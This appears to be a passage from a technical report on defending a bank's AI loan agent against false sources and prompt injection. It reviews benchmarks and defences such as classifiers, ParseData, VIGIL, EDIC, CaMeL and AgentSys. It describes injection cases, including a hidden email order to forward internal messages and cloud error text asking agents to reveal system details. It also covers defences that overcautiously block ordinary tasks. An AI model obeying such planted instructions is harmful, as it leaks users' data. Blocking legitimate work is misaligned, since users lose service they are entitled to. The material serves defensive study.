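Language models don't seem to weigh sources this carefully. Yang and colleagues attached labels to false search results and told six models to take the labels into account. The models adopted 75.4% of the false answers without labels, and between 71.1% and 72.4% when a label named Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X as the source. They adopted 70.3% when the label rated reliability as "Low" and 74.9% when it said "High". The bank should therefore probably apply its source ratings in code, for example by not showing the model information from sources below a minimum rating.

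Prompts helped somewhat more. These are the results for web search:

| Instruction to the model | False answers adopted | Accuracy with correct results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% |
| Compare results with prior knowledge and the task | 67.6% | 90.9% |
| Verify conflicts with further tool calls | 70.0% | 94.2% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 93.3% |

Comparing results with prior knowledge reduced errors most but also made models reject some correct results. Verification didn't cause such rejections, but most of the false answers remained. Kraishan found that adding a line to the prompt asking agents to check each result didn't improve detection.

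Further training didn't solve the problem either. The largest improvement Yang and colleagues got from DPO was 4.7 percentage points, in a model that also lost 1.7 points of accuracy when given correct results.

### The AI Committee

Vallabhaneni, Berkane and Majumder (2025), in *The AI Committee*, divide the checking of web data among several specialised agents. The user supplies a table of data, a description of it and the web address behind each row. The system then works as follows:

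1. A setup agent reads ten sample rows and writes a description of each column, with examples of likely mistakes.
2. A relevance agent rejects rows that are off topic, before the system downloads any pages.
3. One agent identifies the type of page, such as an article or a directory. Another rates the source's reliability from its web address.
4. A fact checker reads the page and judges whether it supports the row.
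5. An arbiter, which is ordinary code without a language model, rejects the row if the page doesn't support it or the source's rating is low.
6. A repair agent tries to correct rejected rows, and an auditor checks its corrections. Another agent looks for further data on the same page.
7. A formatter standardises numbers and dates. Final checks remove duplicates, incomplete rows and obvious nonsense.

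They tested it on 303 rows that a language-model tool had collected about natural disasters, police misconduct and downloads of COVID-19 tracing apps. Three public health researchers independently annotated the data to establish the correct answers. Precision is the share of the system's final rows that were correct, and recall is the share of all correct rows that it produced:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per dataset |
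|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee with GPT-4o mini | 92.7% | 78.7% | 85.1 | $0.30 |
| Committee with GPT-5 | 100.0% | 66.7% | 79.7 | $6.40 |
| Single agent with GPT-5 | 89.5% | 58.9% | 71.0 | $4.95 |
| Fixed rules | 92.4% | 58.2% | 71.4 | Not reported |

The cheapest committee beat the single agent by 14.1 points at about one sixteenth of the cost, but the two used different models as well as different designs. When both used GPT-5, the committee scored 8.7 points higher and cost 29% more. Vallabhaneni and colleagues had refined the prompts on GPT-4o mini, which may also help explain the better result with the smaller model.

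Removing one agent at a time showed that simple formatting mattered most. Without the formatter, F1 fell from 85.1 to 56.9. It fell to 81.2 without the source ratings and to 83.8 without the fact checker. These two smaller drops could be partly due to chance because the datasets are so small.

The source ratings come from the language model's memory of a site's reputation. Vallabhaneni and colleagues saw no wrong ratings in their tests, but a model may have no information about a small employer's website. The committee checks each row mainly against the page it came from, so it can catch an agent's misreading more easily than an error on a reputable page.

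### Bad evidence and good evidence misread

If the loan agent reports the wrong salary, either the payslip was wrong or the agent misread it. A better source would fix only the first problem.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, labelled the main cause of failure in 1,243 unsuccessful runs by eight open-weight search agents:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Chose badly among possible answers or failed to update the choice | 27.2% |
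| Never looked for the decisive evidence | 22.8% |
| Accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question | 19.1% |
| Relied on a source without verifying it | 16.5% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, date or thing | 11.3% |
| Gave an answer with no support | 3.0% |

The first, third and fifth causes, in which the agent mishandled information it had, account for about 58% of failures. In a quarter of all failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had retrieved.

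These figures probably understate the share of failures caused by bad tools, because the annotators discarded runs in which the environment was at fault, such as those where every search returned nothing. Only one person labelled each run, starting from suggestions by Claude Opus 4.6.

Searching more reduced failures from missing evidence but exposed failures from poor choices and broken conditions. Missing evidence caused 29% to 33% of failures among agents that made few tool calls, and 16% to 19% among those that made many. In the second group, poor choices and broken conditions caused more than half of failures. Agents also rarely noticed that they had gone wrong, and made another 16.7 tool calls on average after the error that decided the outcome.

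In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 2,790 runs with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They divided each run into segments and marked those with harmful errors. Only 2.9% of retrieval segments had one, compared with 60.5% of decision segments and 51.8% of segments spent writing the final answer. Even among runs with a correct final answer, 36.9% contained an error.

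In one run, the agent had to identify a snooker match from clues about both players. It settled on a match before checking all the clues, then used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a clue about the loser. The year was correct, so checking the source wouldn't have caught the mistake.

To find such errors, Wang and colleagues have a model keep a ledger of the agent's claims. For each claim, the model records where the agent introduced it, where it first affected the answer and which later steps relied on it. The model then labels the evidence for the claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. A weakly supported guess counts as an error only if the agent later treats it as settled.

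Depending on the model, the ledger raised F1 for finding faulty segments from 22–34 to 48–55, but it identified the first error in only 20% to 24% of runs. It also analyzes runs after they finish, so the bank could use it to review past cases but would have to adapt it to stop an error before a decision.

### When cross-checking fails

Comparing sources is useful because two independent sources are unlikely to make the same mistake. The odds calculation depends on this independence. If three business directories copied one wrong registry entry, they should count as one source, and treating them as three would raise the estimated chance that the employer had closed from 31% to 88%.

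Identical wording or a shared unusual error can reveal copying, but tracing each claim to its origin is safer. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), researchers altered the results of data tools without changing the underlying data. One result placed the highest revenue beside the wrong shop, and checking the original rows would have corrected it. A scripted check of the raw data could recover the right answer in all 119 tasks they tested.

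Repeating a tool call helps only if the fault is temporary. In the counting tasks by Dip and colleagues, agents that sent every call twice still answered wrongly in 74.4% of faulty runs, slightly more than without a check. On a different benchmark, where faults occurred only once, repeating every call led to success in 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. Repeating a call can also repeat a payment or a booking, so the harness should repeat only requests that change nothing.

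When the agent's own model reviewed each call, 73.8% of answers were wrong. When a separate model reviewed the calls but saw only the tool's result, 70.8% were still wrong, even though the harness blocked every result the model flagged. Giving that model access to the extra consistency queries cut this to 6.1%. A reviewer therefore needs evidence that the agent didn't have.

Reports from subagents also need checking. Yang and colleagues found that when agents used a subagent's report to answer questions about long documents, they adopted 94.7% of the false claims in it. A subagent should return the passages that support its claims, so that the main agent or a separate program can check those claims.

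Counting votes can also discard useful evidence. Liang and colleagues had one model audit failed searches in three ways, then compared two methods of combining the reports. On a sample of 300 runs, a vote identified the exact step that caused the failure 44.3% of the time. Having the model judge the reports against the record of the run raised this to 49.0%, partly because the model could choose a minority report that had better evidence.

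The bank could compare the count of 7 missed payments with the applicant's statements from another bank, which record each payment separately. A summary from its own customer database would be a weaker check, because the figure in it may have come from the same payment service.

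## Screening retrieved text for instructions

Comparing sources can expose a false salary on a payslip, but it won't stop an agent from obeying an instruction hidden in the same file. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example of this kind of attack, called prompt injection, in which an email contains a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

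Screening tries to find or remove instructions planted in retrieved text before the agent acts on them. The two most important measures are the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes. The second is needed because a filter could stop every attack by blocking everything.

### Why commands and data look alike to a model

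Most software can keep commands and data separate. For example, a bank's database can accept a query with a blank for the customer's name and treat whatever the customer types there as a name, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no such blank, because it receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the tool results as one sequence of tokens.

Markers show where a tool result begins and ends, and models learn in training to give the text between them less authority. But this is only a learned tendency, and some text can overcome it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and traces every attack on agents' tools to misplaced trust.

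### Instructions the agent should follow

An agent that ignores every instruction in retrieved data can't do some of the tasks users give it. For example, a user might tell an agent to order the ingredients for a recipe on a web page and set the oven as the recipe directs. That request authorizes the agent to follow the page's cooking instructions, but not a line on the same page that asks for the user's address book.

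Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identify, Classify, Act*, measured how much a blanket rule against following instructions in retrieved text makes models ignore useful ones. They put useful instructions, such as formatting rules in software documentation, and harmful ones into realistic documents. The small model Qwen3-4B followed 72.5% of the useful instructions and rejected 67.2% of the harmful ones. SecAlign, a method that trains a model to disregard injected instructions, raised rejection to 81.8% but cut the share of useful instructions followed to 56.9%. A related method raised Llama-3.1-8B's rejection of harmful instructions from 74.9% to 91.9% but cut the share of useful ones it followed from 85.5% to 68.1%.

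The loan agent would have the same problem with the bank's lending manual, which might include an instruction to send applications with foreign payslips to a specialist team.

### Alibaba Cloud's instructions to visiting agents

Unwanted instructions can also come from a legitimate service. In December 2026, the Chinese cloud computing provider Alibaba Cloud said that its official command-line tool had returned error responses containing instructions for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer had used the tool normally for about an hour when calls to several services began to fail. Some returned a long block of English text that asked the agent to send back:

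- the computer's login name and the email address attached to the user's code
- its public IP address
- the agent's name and model
- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and permitted tools

The developer's queries needed none of this. Alibaba Cloud said that a high rate of calls had triggered a security measure meant to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use. It promised to stop returning such measures as prompts. Its explanation doesn't fully account for the response, because the developer also got it after a single request containing the tool's exact identifier. One other forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, and there is no evidence that any agent handed over data.

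The developer confirmed that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, so a provenance check would have accepted the response. Checking the response's form might have led to its rejection, since a request for a list of servers should return server records.

### Scoring each passage

An injection classifier is a small model trained on examples of injections and harmless text. The harness runs it on each tool result and blocks any result that scores above a threshold.

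*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) tested an open classifier, DeBERTa Detector, on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. The agents used gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B. Under the strongest of three attacks, the classifier cut the attack's success rate from 22–30% to 4–6%.

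The classifier also made the agents much less useful. With no attack present, Qwen3-32B completed 84% of tasks without the classifier and 37% with it. False alarms probably caused most of that loss, because there was nothing to block. The classifier needs little compute compared with the agent's own model, but developers have to keep updating it as attacks change.

Anthropic runs similar checks, which it calls probes, on tool results in many of its products. Its coding agent, Claude Code, adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. How much the second layer adds depends on whether both layers miss the same attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks, 1% get through when their failures are independent and 10% when they miss exactly the same ones.

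#### How false alarms add up

Suppose the bank handles 400 applications a day and the agent reads 25 documents for each, or 10,000 in total. Even with a false positive rate of only 0.5%, a classifier would flag about 50 harmless documents a day. If two documents a day contained an injection and the classifier caught 90% of them, staff would review about 28 harmless documents for every real attack. They might well start approving flagged documents without reading them.

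False alarms would also delay applicants. If an applicant submits 25 harmless documents, the chance that at least one sets off an alarm is 1 − 0.995²⁵, or about 12%, so 47 applications would be delayed each day. To delay only one application in a hundred, the bank would need a false positive rate of about 0.04%, or one document in 2,500.

These figures are based on the assumption that false alarms are random, but false alarms tend to affect documents that resemble attacks. An applicant who writes "please ignore my previous letter" may trigger one every time. NotInject tests for this with 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. Shi and colleagues found that an undefended Qwen3-4B handled 93.2% of the prompts correctly, compared with 72.8% after SecAlign training. The SecAlign-trained model handled 65.5% correctly when the prompts contained three words typical of injections.

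### Keeping only the data the task needs

Instead of looking for bad text, a filter can keep only the useful data. An agent that needs an employer's email address may call a tool that also returns a postal address, a description and comments, any of which could contain an injection. Yu and colleagues call their method for this ParseData:

1. Before the agent uses a tool, a model states what data it expects, in what format, and what values would make sense.
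2. The harness runs the tool.
3. The model extracts only the data that fits this description.
4. The harness puts the extracted data into the agent's context and discards the rest.

If the loan agent needs a monthly salary, it might expect a number between 0 and 50,000. A sentence that orders it to approve the loan doesn't fit, so the parser should drop it. But the parser is also a language model that reads the malicious text, so an attacker could try to mislead it. For data with a fixed format, such as a date, the bank could use ordinary code, which doesn't follow instructions in the text it processes.

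#### A trial read

Parsing is less useful when the agent needs a whole text, such as an applicant's letter. For these cases, Yu and colleagues add CheckTool, which tests what the text makes a model do:

1. Give the text to the model and see whether it tries to call a tool.
2. If it doesn't, pass the text to the agent.
3. If it does, either reject the text or ask the model to delete the passages that prompted the call.
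4. Pass on what remains.

They compared both methods with other defences under the strongest attack. The ranges cover the three models:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22–30% | 49–84% |
| Mark where retrieved data begins and ends | 13–25% | 51–80% |
| Repeat the user's request after the data | 12–17% | 55–77% |
| Choose the permitted tools in advance | 5.6–7.9% | 44–72% |
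| DeBERTa classifier | 4.1–6.3% | 34–39% |
| ParseData, then CheckTool | 0–0.5% | 29–48% |
| CheckTool, then ParseData | 0–0.3% | 28–44% |

The combinations stopped nearly all of these attacks but greatly reduced task completion. Qwen3-32B completed 84% of tasks without them, and 45% or 37% with them, depending on the order. CheckTool caused much of this drop, because models that reason more were more likely to mistake harmless data for a trigger and delete something the task needed.

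ParseData alone may be a better choice for some models. When Qwen3-32B could see the whole conversation while it parsed, it completed 72% of ordinary tasks, and the average success rate of the three attacks fell from about 14% to 0.9%. (Yu and colleagues give 10.3% and 0.7%, but their averages include the runs with no attack, in which the rate is always zero.) With the same setup, Llama 3.1 70B completed only 26% of tasks, down from 49% with no defence. The bank would therefore have to test the setup on the model it uses.

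ParseData takes two extra model calls for each tool result, one to describe the data and one to extract it. CheckTool takes one more, or two if it has to delete something. An agent that makes 100 tool calls would need 300 to 400 extra model calls to use both.

Neither method can catch a false value in the right format. If a document gives an attacker's account number as the applicant's, the number parses correctly and doesn't prompt an unexpected tool call, so the bank pays the loan to the attacker. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and know of no thorough benchmark for it. To catch the false number, the bank would have to compare it with another record.

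### Checking the action before committing to it

Tool descriptions and error messages are hard to screen because an agent often has to follow the instructions in them. For example, a tool may require dates in a certain format. An attacker who controls a tool can present a harmful instruction as another requirement, much as Alibaba Cloud's response presented its questions as a condition of service.

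Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, designed a defence that covers tools as well as ordinary data:

1. Using only the user's request, a model writes an outline of the task and a list of limits. For a travel booking, one limit might be that payments can go only to merchants.
2. A sanitiser rewrites tool descriptions and results as neutral statements. If a description demands that the agent run the tool first, the new version says only what the tool is for.
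3. The agent proposes several possible sequences of actions without carrying them out.
4. A verifier rejects any sequence that breaks a limit, then checks whether the others are needed for the user's request.
5. The agent carries out a sequence that passes. If none does, it goes back and looks for another. It saves approved sequences for later tasks.

VIGIL's developers tested it on SIREN, their own benchmark. SIREN has 959 attacks delivered through tool descriptions, results and error messages, and 949 attacks from AgentDojo delivered through ordinary data such as emails. They compared VIGIL with several defences, including MELON, which repeats a step with the user's request hidden. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the retrieved data probably caused it.

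| Model and defence | Success of attacks through tools | Success of attacks through data | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max, none | 73.8% | 38.9% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-max, MELON | 36.7% | 0.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-max, VIGIL | 8.1% | 0.3% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 58.9% | 16.6% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 32.6% | 0.4% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, VIGIL | 12.0% | 0.2% | 40.8% |

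VIGIL's advantage is against attacks through tools. MELON is simpler and did about as well against attacks in ordinary data. With Gemini, both defences lowered the agent's score on ordinary tasks by over 20 points, which Lin and colleagues attribute in VIGIL's case to an overcautious verifier. Even with VIGIL, the agent both resisted a tool attack and finished the user's task in only 27.5% of cases with Qwen3-max and 18.5% with Gemini, compared with 16.0% and 12.9% for undefended agents.

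VIGIL was weakest against malicious tools that were presented as improved versions of ordinary ones. These attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time with Qwen3-max and 38.0% with Gemini. An attractive description contains no command for a sanitiser to remove, so the problem is whether the description is true and where it came from.

#### What the sanitiser and the verifier contribute

Lin and colleagues also tested VIGIL with one part removed at a time, using Qwen3-max. Attacks through data succeeded 0.3% of the time against the full system, about 7% without the verifier and 12.3% without the sanitiser. For attacks through tools, the rates were 8.1% against the full system, 24.2% without the sanitiser and about 45% without the verifier.

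Sanitisers also produce false positives. An applicant's letter might say "please use my new address" or "call my employer after 5 p.m.", and a sanitiser that strips out requests could remove the request she wrote to make. The bank should keep the original letter so that a person can check it.

VIGIL also takes time, because the agent considers several plans and a model checks them. Over 100 tasks in a row, checking time leveled off as the agent reused approved sequences, even with 3,074 tools. But complex tasks can still add a lot of computation. Reusing an approval also seems risky, because the tool may have changed since.

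The fixed limits can also block steps a task needs, because nobody can list every permitted step beforehand when the task depends on what the agent reads, as with the recipe. In the loan case, the limits may not help at all. The agent's job is to recommend approval, refusal or review, so an agent that obeys a hidden instruction to approve is still within its limits. A verifier would probably let the approval through, and CheckTool would find no suspicious tool call.

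### Judging each instruction separately

Shi and colleagues train the model itself to decide which instructions to follow. Their method, EDIC, works as follows:

1. Take real documents, such as emails and medical guidelines, and add a useful instruction, a harmful one or both.
2. Train a judge model to read an answer and decide, for each instruction, whether the answer followed it.
3. Train a second model on examples that identify each instruction, classify it and then respond.
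4. Train the second model further with rewards from the judge. It gains for each useful instruction it follows and loses for each harmful one.

Suppose a letter to the bank contains a request to quote a reference number and an order to approve the loan. If both count equally, the model scores 1 for obeying only the request, 0 for obeying both or neither, and −1 for obeying only the order. A model that always obeys or always refuses therefore scores 0.

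Qwen3-4B performed better when it trained on documents that each contained both harmful and useful instructions. It rejected 91.2% of harmful instructions and followed 89.5% of useful ones, compared with 82.6% and 84.2% when each document contained only one kind.

| Measure | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful instructions followed | 72.5% | 89.5% | 85.5% | 91.7% |
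| Harmful instructions rejected | 67.2% | 91.2% | 74.9% | 92.8% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 4.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Tasks completed, AgentDojo | 42.1% | 46.8% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| Attack success, CyberSecEval 2 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 28.6% | 2.5% |
| Harmless prompts handled correctly, NotInject | 93.2% | 88.8% | 91.4% | 87.4% |

EDIC is the only method here that improved both safety and usefulness on AgentDojo for every model tested. Llama's low attack rates on that benchmark are weak evidence of safety because it could complete only 6.6% of ordinary tasks before training, so it was probably also bad at completing the attacker's. On NotInject, EDIC made mistakes on about one in nine harmless prompts. That is a high error rate for a bank, although these prompts are harder than typical letters.

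The first two rows of the table use test documents made in the same way as the training documents. In both, each harmful instruction followed a stock phrase of the kind attackers use. The model may therefore have learned partly to recognise those phrases, and could do worse on a harmful instruction written in ordinary language. Shi and colleagues say their results may underestimate attackers who write injections specifically to defeat EDIC.

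EDIC also requires retraining the agent's model, so a bank that rents a closed model can't use EDIC. Nobody has shown that it works as well in larger models or over long runs with many tool calls.

### Attackers who adapt

The tests of ParseData, CheckTool, VIGIL and EDIC all used attacks fixed in advance. A real attacker can try a message, see whether it works and change it. Suppose a filter blocks 990 of the 1,000 attacks in a test set. Its measured failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds one of the ten it missed can send it to every agent that uses the filter, and nearly all of those attacks may succeed.

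Results also depend on who is attacking, so testing with humans alone can make a model look much safer than it is. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections and tested it on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

The success rate of a single attack is also a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do. According to VentureBeat, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, a single attack on an agent that controls a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. If the attempts on the screen agent had been independent, the success rate would have passed 95% by the 16th, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

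Newer models are far more resistant. Anthropic reports these results, in which an attack counts as successful if any attempt works:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was again weakest when controlling a screen, at 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding.

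The security company Gray Swan ran these tests, using a benchmark it had built with the British and American governments' AI institutes and with model developers. That makes the results more credible than if Anthropic had run the tests entirely by itself, though Anthropic chose which results to publish. The Claude models ran without defences specific to prompt injection. They had Anthropic's general safety classifiers, which sent about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to an older model, but the attack success rate was about the same whichever model answered.

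The benchmark's 1,804 attacks come from public competitions, and Gray Swan picked ones that worked on many models. Anthropic left out models that competitors had attacked directly, because attacks written for a particular model work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means nobody had adapted the attacks to Fable 5.1, so the 1.0% figure is probably too low for an attacker who studies that model.

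OpenAI's published attack success rates are also low. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports August 2026 figures showing that 2.94% to 3.77% of attacks hidden in retrieved content succeeded against three versions of GPT-5.6. When the attack was in the user's own message, one version failed about 0.05% of the time. These are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, so they don't measure the chance of a breach in actual use, and they aren't comparable with Gray Swan's figures.

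Attacks that build up over several sessions are even harder to measure, and Chu found no benchmark for them. An attacker might, for example, plant something in an agent's memory that takes effect weeks later.

The bank would learn more from attacks on its own agent than from any published rate. Its testers should know which filters the agent uses, have many attempts and be free to change their approach after each failure. They should include attacks that only try to change the agent's recommendation, since most of the benchmarks test for unauthorised actions. The bank should also run several thousand of its own harmless documents through the filter. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below one in 2,500, it would need about 7,500 documents with no false alarms.

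## Limiting what unchecked data can influence

Screening can miss an attack, so another approach is to assume that some hostile text will reach a model and to restrict what that text can change.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant between two language models so that the one that reads untrusted text can't act. Google DeepMind researchers developed this idea into CaMeL, a system they published in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after seeing very little progress for two and a half years.

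### Fixing the plan before reading

Anything an ordinary agent reads can affect its next step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that in CaMeL, a planning model writes a complete program using only the user's request, and separate software, called the interpreter, then runs it. The planning model never reads the emails, web pages or documents involved.

Suppose a loan officer tells the bank's agent, "Pay out loan 4417, using the account number in the applicant's latest email." The planning model might write:

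```
loan    = get_loan(4417)
email   = get_latest_email(loan.applicant)
account = read(email, "Which account should we pay?", AccountNumber)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=loan.amount)
```

If the email also contains a hidden order to forward the bank's customer list, the order has no effect, because the program has no line that forwards anything. The attacker can't add one, since the planning model finished writing the program before the interpreter opened the email.

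### Reading with a model that can't act

On the third line, the interpreter passes the email to a second model, which has no tools. This reading model has to return an account number, which the interpreter stores under the name `account`. The planning model chose that name but never receives the number, so hostile text in the email can change the number but not the steps.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that ranks types of answer by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice among eight options carries three, and free text has no fixed limit. Costa and colleagues consider a single yes or no unlikely to carry a prompt injection, so they suggest letting the planning model see it. An email that may or may not ask for a meeting would go through these steps:

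1. The planning model asks the reading model whether the email requests a meeting, and allows only yes or no.
2. The planning model looks at the answer. If it is no, the task ends.
3. If it is yes, the planning model asks for the date, time and participants, which stay hidden behind a name.
4. The planning model passes that name to the calendar tool, and the software fills in the details.

Restricting a field to a data type limits commands much better than it limits false values. For example, an eight-digit account number carries about 27 bits, which is too little for a useful instruction but enough to identify any one of 100 million accounts, including an attacker's.

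Costa and colleagues left strict types out of their benchmark tests because most of the tasks didn't need them, so their results don't show how much protection these types add.

### Labelling each value with its origin

CaMeL and FIDES use information-flow control, labeling every value to record whether it came from a trusted source. A value calculated from several others takes the least trusted label among them, so if the agent adds a salary from a payslip to one from the bank's own records, the total is untrusted. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a rule for that tool.

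A second label records who may read a value. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read an applicant's credit report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read her medical letter, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The software would block any email of the summary to Ann.

Ordinary permissions are less precise than this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox (a restricted environment for running software) allows email at all, an injected prompt can make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message.

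In FIDES, the planning model chooses one step at a time instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. The software replaces untrusted results with names, so the model doesn't see their contents. The model can open a hidden result when it needs to, but from then on everything in its context counts as untrusted and the rules block most consequential actions.

### Tracing a payment to a new account

Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule for payments under which neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted data. Applied to the loan officer's request, it works like this:

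| Value | Where it came from | Label | May `send_money` use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `loan.amount`, £8,000 | The bank's loan record | Trusted | Yes |
| `email` | Outside the bank | Untrusted | No |
| `account`, a new account number | The reading model, from the email | Untrusted | No |

The interpreter stops at the fourth line. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can either block such an action or ask the user to confirm it. The bank would want CaMeL to ask, because people do change accounts. The officer should see the old and new account numbers and a note that the new one came from an email. She can then call the applicant at the phone number in the bank's records and approve the payment if the applicant confirms the change.

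The software never has to determine whether the email is genuine. The drawback is that every legitimate change of account also requires a phone call.

The rule works only if the data is labelled correctly. In one task Costa and colleagues used, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. They had labelled the amounts and dates as trusted and the subject lines as untrusted. The agent judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password without reading any subject line. This didn't break the rule, but someone able to send the user a large payment might be able to trigger the same change.

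#### Rules about the order of steps

CaMeL's rules apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express "don't pay a new account until someone has phoned the applicant". CaMeLoT, an extension built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs. It maps every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends the planning model a description of that path and prompts it for a new program.

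CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote for a computer security team's agent, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't express, so the comparison shows what the extension adds but not how often an agent would need it. CaMeLoT can't replace the checks made while the program runs. It fully covered only 22 of the 28 security rules in CaMeL's benchmark, because some rules depend on facts known only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file.

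### What the restrictions cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. They compared it with an ordinary agent, and with the same agent after adding labels and rules but no hidden values:

| | Ordinary agent | With labels and rules | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Office tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks completed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
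| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat tasks completed | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly, and the completion rates are for runs with no attack. FIDES needs the rules, since 21 attacks succeeded without them. But with rules alone, the agent completed far fewer tasks outside travel, because once it read an untrusted email or file, everything afterwards counted as untrusted. Hiding values recovered part of that loss.

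Some of the remaining failures are by design, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules prevent. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mixed up the names of hidden values. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of other agents. But when Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reran it for *AgentSys* using the small model GPT-4o mini, CaMeL completed 30.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent. It also used over seven times as many tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of 97 tasks. Both CaMeL and CaMeLoT blocked another 17 tasks, none of which contained an attack.

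The choice of planning model probably explains much of the disagreement, because a weak model writes programs that don't do what the user asked. Wen and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own system. Newer models would probably lose less performance with CaMeL, but it probably still has drawbacks. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than prompts and filters.

### AgentSys: a separate worker for each tool result

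AgentSys, which Wen and colleagues released in February 2026, still lets an agent change its plan but isolates the reading of external data. One reason is that attacks succeed more often the longer hostile text stays in the context. In undefended runs with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the hostile text arrived in the first result, 15% when it arrived in the second and 6% when it arrived in the third.

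AgentSys handles each tool result as follows:

1. Before calling a tool, the main agent lists the fields it wants back, such as a name and an email address, and the type of each.
2. A worker agent reads the tool's result. It sees neither the user's request nor the main agent's conversation.
3. The worker fills in the fields. If it needs more data, it can call further tools, and each of those calls gets a worker of its own.
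4. If a worker tries to use a tool that changes something, for instance by sending a message, another model checks the call. This checker sees the user's request and the list of calls so far, but none of the retrieved text.
5. If the checker refuses, a sanitiser deletes anything in the result that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, it reports failure.
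6. The main agent receives the completed fields and discards the rest.

These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed with no attack | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 63.5% | 0.82 million |
| CaMeL | 0% | 30.0% | 6.09 million |
| AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% | 3.25 million |
| AgentSys without checker or sanitiser | 2.2% | 56.1% | Not reported |

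Isolation provides most of the protection, cutting the attack success rate to 2.2% by itself. The checker and the sanitiser mainly help the agent recover and finish its task. Overall, AgentSys is almost as useful as the undefended agent, but it uses four times as many tokens.

Its protection is looser than CaMeL's. The main agent accepts any result that parses as JSON, a standard data format, so nothing strictly enforces the list of fields. A text field can also carry an instruction, for example in place of someone's name. Wen and colleagues tried attacks designed to exploit this weakness, including some that a model rewrote after each failure. The attack success rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in banking.

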